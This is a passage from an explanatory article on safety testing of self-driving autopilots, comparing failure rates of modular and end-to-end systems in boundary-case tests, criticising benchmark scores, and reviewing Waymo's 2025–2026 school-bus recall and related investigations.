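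$$T \le \frac{x_a}{v_l} \qquad \text{and} \qquad B(V) \le x_f$$

*T* is the time the self-driving car needs to reach the meeting point, and *V* is its speed when it gets there. *B*(*V*) is its braking distance from that speed, *x*ₐ is the arriving car's distance from the meeting point, *v*ₗ is the speed limit, and *x*<sub>f</sub> is the distance from the meeting point to the stationary car. The researchers measured how each autopilot accelerates and brakes to fill in these values.

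Suppose a car waits 10 metres before the meeting point and can accelerate at 2 m/s². It reaches the point after 3.2 seconds, travelling at 6.3 m/s. If the other car is approaching at the speed limit of 15 m/s, it must be at least 47 metres from the meeting point for the first car to go first. If the first car can brake at 6 m/s², the stationary car must also be at least 3.3 metres beyond the meeting point. The hardest test the car can pass by going first has exactly these two distances. If either is shorter, the car has to wait. The researchers concentrated their tests around these limits, where an autopilot has to switch from waiting to going.

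Starting from rest, Apollo could have merged safely ahead of a car 59.5 metres away. But in a test with the other car 90 metres away, it waited until that car had reached the meeting point, then drove into its side. At 15 m/s, Apollo merged ahead of cars 65 to 80 metres away, which had to stop for it, but waited for cars 105 to 150 metres away, when it could have gone first safely. In many of the lane-change tests, its software failed.

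### The same tests on end-to-end autopilots

The group then tested four end-to-end autopilots (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*). *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compares the results for all eight autopilots. The percentages below are the share of tests in which the autopilot made an unsafe choice around the switch from waiting to going. The last column gives the tests that an autopilot failed after passing a harder version.

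| Autopilot | Merging | Changing lanes | Crossing at a yield sign | Crossing at traffic lights | Failed easier tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (modular) | 0.8% | 29.4% | 55.4% | 27.9% | Lane changes, 3.9% |
| Autoware (modular) | 18.0% | Never changed lanes | 61.2% | 16.7% | None |
| Carla (modular) | 9.0% | 17.5%, and stuck from 2 of 4 starts | 47.5% | Stuck from 2 of 4 starts | None |
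| LGSVL (modular) | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | Unsafe from all 4 starts | None |
| InterFuser (end-to-end) | 5.1% | 12.5% | 65.5% | 6.7% | Merging, 1.7%; lane changes, 3.8% |
| MILE (end-to-end) | 9.5% | Never changed lanes | 60.3% | 16.0% | Traffic lights, 7.3% |
| Transfuser (end-to-end) | 6.8% | Never changed lanes | 71.5% | Never crossed | Merging, 4.2% |
| LMDrive (end-to-end) | 2.5% | Never changed lanes | Failed almost always | Failed throughout | Merging, 4.9% |

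These failure rates come from deliberately hard tests, so they do not directly measure accidents per mile. In many of the failures at yield signs, the car broke the rules by entering a junction while another car was still crossing it, but no collision followed.

The percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the two designs either. The end-to-end autopilots started at 0 or 4 m/s, while Apollo's tests went up to 20 m/s. According to Li and colleagues (2024), the simulator gave the modular autopilots a ready description of their surroundings, whereas the end-to-end ones had to work from simulated sensor data. A low failure rate can also understate a fault. InterFuser failed only 6.7% of the traffic-light tests, but it drove through red lights in further trials. It had passed many of the original tests because it happened to be safe to go.

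The types of failure are more informative. All four end-to-end autopilots failed some tests after passing harder ones, but only one modular autopilot, Apollo, did. This matters because engineers commonly test the worst case and assume that a system that passes it can handle easier ones. Some end-to-end autopilots also left the road or took the wrong route, which no modular one did. In one test, LMDrive merged correctly ahead of a car 35 metres away. When the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both, although the second car should have made no difference.

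Repeating the same test could give a different result. Each end-to-end autopilot was run five times on each test because the simulator could produce different sensor data for the same situation. In one merging test, InterFuser's five runs had four different outcomes, including a crash and a safe merge. Even a deterministic, frozen network can behave this way if its decision depends on tiny differences in the input.

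### Modular is not the same as correct by construction

All four modular autopilots failed, even though they had separate planners and readable interfaces. They show that a modular design can fail when nobody has written precise contracts for the modules and proved that the code meets those contracts.

Braking for a stationary obstacle is one of the simplest tasks a planner has. A car that slows at a constant 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop from 30 m/s. After 12 metres it has slowed to 27.5 m/s and has 63 metres left, which is the distance it would need if it had started braking at that speed. One successful test from 30 m/s therefore also covers braking from every lower speed.

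Seven of the eight autopilots lacked this consistency, including three of the modular ones. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it started braking at that speed than when it had slowed to it from 30 m/s. For Autoware the difference was 22 metres. An engineer who tested only the higher speed would have greatly underestimated the stopping distance from the lower one.

All eight autopilots were inconsistent when accelerating. In one test, the Carla autopilot started at 5 m/s, reached 6.3 m/s after 2.7 metres, and crossed safely ahead of another car. When the researchers started a new test from the 2.7-metre point at 6.3 m/s, with the other car where it had been at that moment, the autopilot accelerated less and crashed.

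Li and colleagues propose a remedy close to correct-by-construction design. If the planner calculates each step only from the current state of the car and its surroundings, starting it from any intermediate point of a manoeuvre produces the rest of that manoeuvre. The developer can establish this from the design, and a single passed test then covers all the later states on its path. A planner with separate inputs for speed and distance can work this way. The researchers find it hard to imagine how an end-to-end system could guarantee by design that passing a hard test implies passing easier ones. That seems right for networks that work from camera images. A small learned planner with a few physical inputs is more promising, since a developer can constrain its weights or verify it.

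LGSVL was the only autopilot that braked consistently, yet it failed at traffic lights from every starting state, so consistent braking alone did not make it safe. The tests cover only short encounters with one conflicting car, so a planner that passed them all could still mishandle a cyclist or roadworks.

### What benchmark scores measure

Developers often compare driving networks by their scores on standard simulated routes. The Carla Leaderboard score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. Li and colleagues ran the four end-to-end autopilots on four sets of Leaderboard routes. InterFuser scored highest on all four, although it had driven through red lights in the other tests. MILE scored 65.9 on one set and 10.0 on another, so a score can depend more on the routes than on the autopilot.

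The scores also mix avoidable and possibly unavoidable accidents. On one set of routes, MILE had 81 distinct collisions with vehicles or pedestrians, 69 of them in situations designed to be abnormal. Some of those 69 may have been unavoidable. LMDrive had no collisions in the abnormal situations on the same routes, but it completed only 24% of the distance on average.

Other benchmarks compare the network's proposed path with the path a human took in a recording, without letting the network drive. A path half a metre to the left of the human's gets the same score as one half a metre to the right, even if a pedestrian is standing on one side. Guan and colleagues conclude that such scores alone are limited evidence of safe driving, because they often miss collisions, rule violations and failures to recover from the network's own mistakes.

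Waymo's crash statistics do measure safety on real roads, but they cover one company's whole service and include no rival design for comparison.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this, usually slowing or stopping at first, then moving off while the lights were still flashing. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. The starting date suggests that an update introduced the fault, which would make it a negative flip on a public road.

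The violations continued after Waymo updated its software. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the Austin school district counted five in November after the update. The district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Tanya Topka, the head of defect investigations at NHTSA, asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and would file a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. It said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service near schools, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports.

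*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 Austin's count had risen from 19 to 23 and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most incidents came after the fix, but the inquiry does not establish that the fix failed.

Waymo told the press it was confident in the fix but did not describe how it had tested it. Road driving alone could not have quickly confirmed that the fix worked. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 3,000, showing with 95% confidence that the cars fail in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters would take 30,000 encounters without a violation, or ten weeks. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing, reports that Waymo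 finished installing the fix on 17 November, twelve days after the release identified in the recall as corrected. Simulations and staged tests could have added evidence sooner if they reproduced the situations in which the cars had failed.

The public figures are also too limited to show how much the fix helped. Bot Mutiny notes that the total number of incidents is hidden. A majority of violations after the fix could be consistent with a lower rate if the later period was much longer or the fleet drove more. But if the violations ended in March 2026, when Waymo says its citations did, the later period lasted about four months, not much longer than the three months between the August release and the completed fix. Austin had 19 cases in roughly three months and then four more in nine weeks, which suggests some improvement, though the numbers are small and the nine weeks included the winter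 holidays.

Retraining a driving network might not have fixed the cause of at least one of the later cases. On 12 January, the car in Austin asked a remote assistant about the bus, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Federal investigators could see where this decision had gone wrong because the system kept a readable question and answer. A network that turned sensor data directly into driving commands would have left only the recordings and the command.

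Stopping for school buses is also one of the few driving requirements that a developer can state almost completely in one sentence. Apart from exceptions such as divided roads, the car must not pass while the red lights flash or the stop arm is out. Engineers could prove that a final check on the path enforces this rule, and the check could override a remote assistant's mistaken answer. The check would still depend on perception to detect the lights and the arm, but in most of these cases the cars had slowed or stopped, so they had probably detected the bus.

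Another investigation concerns driving near schools, where the right behavior is harder to write as a rule. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison starts from 17 mph, so it doesn't address whether the car should have been driving more slowly. According to Blad, NHTSA is examining the car's "intended behavior in school zones" at pick-up and drop-off times. The developer of a modular system can point to the rule that sets the speed there and defend it. If a network has learned its speed from examples, its developer can show the examples and the resulting speeds, but may have no written statement of the intended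 behavior to compare them with.
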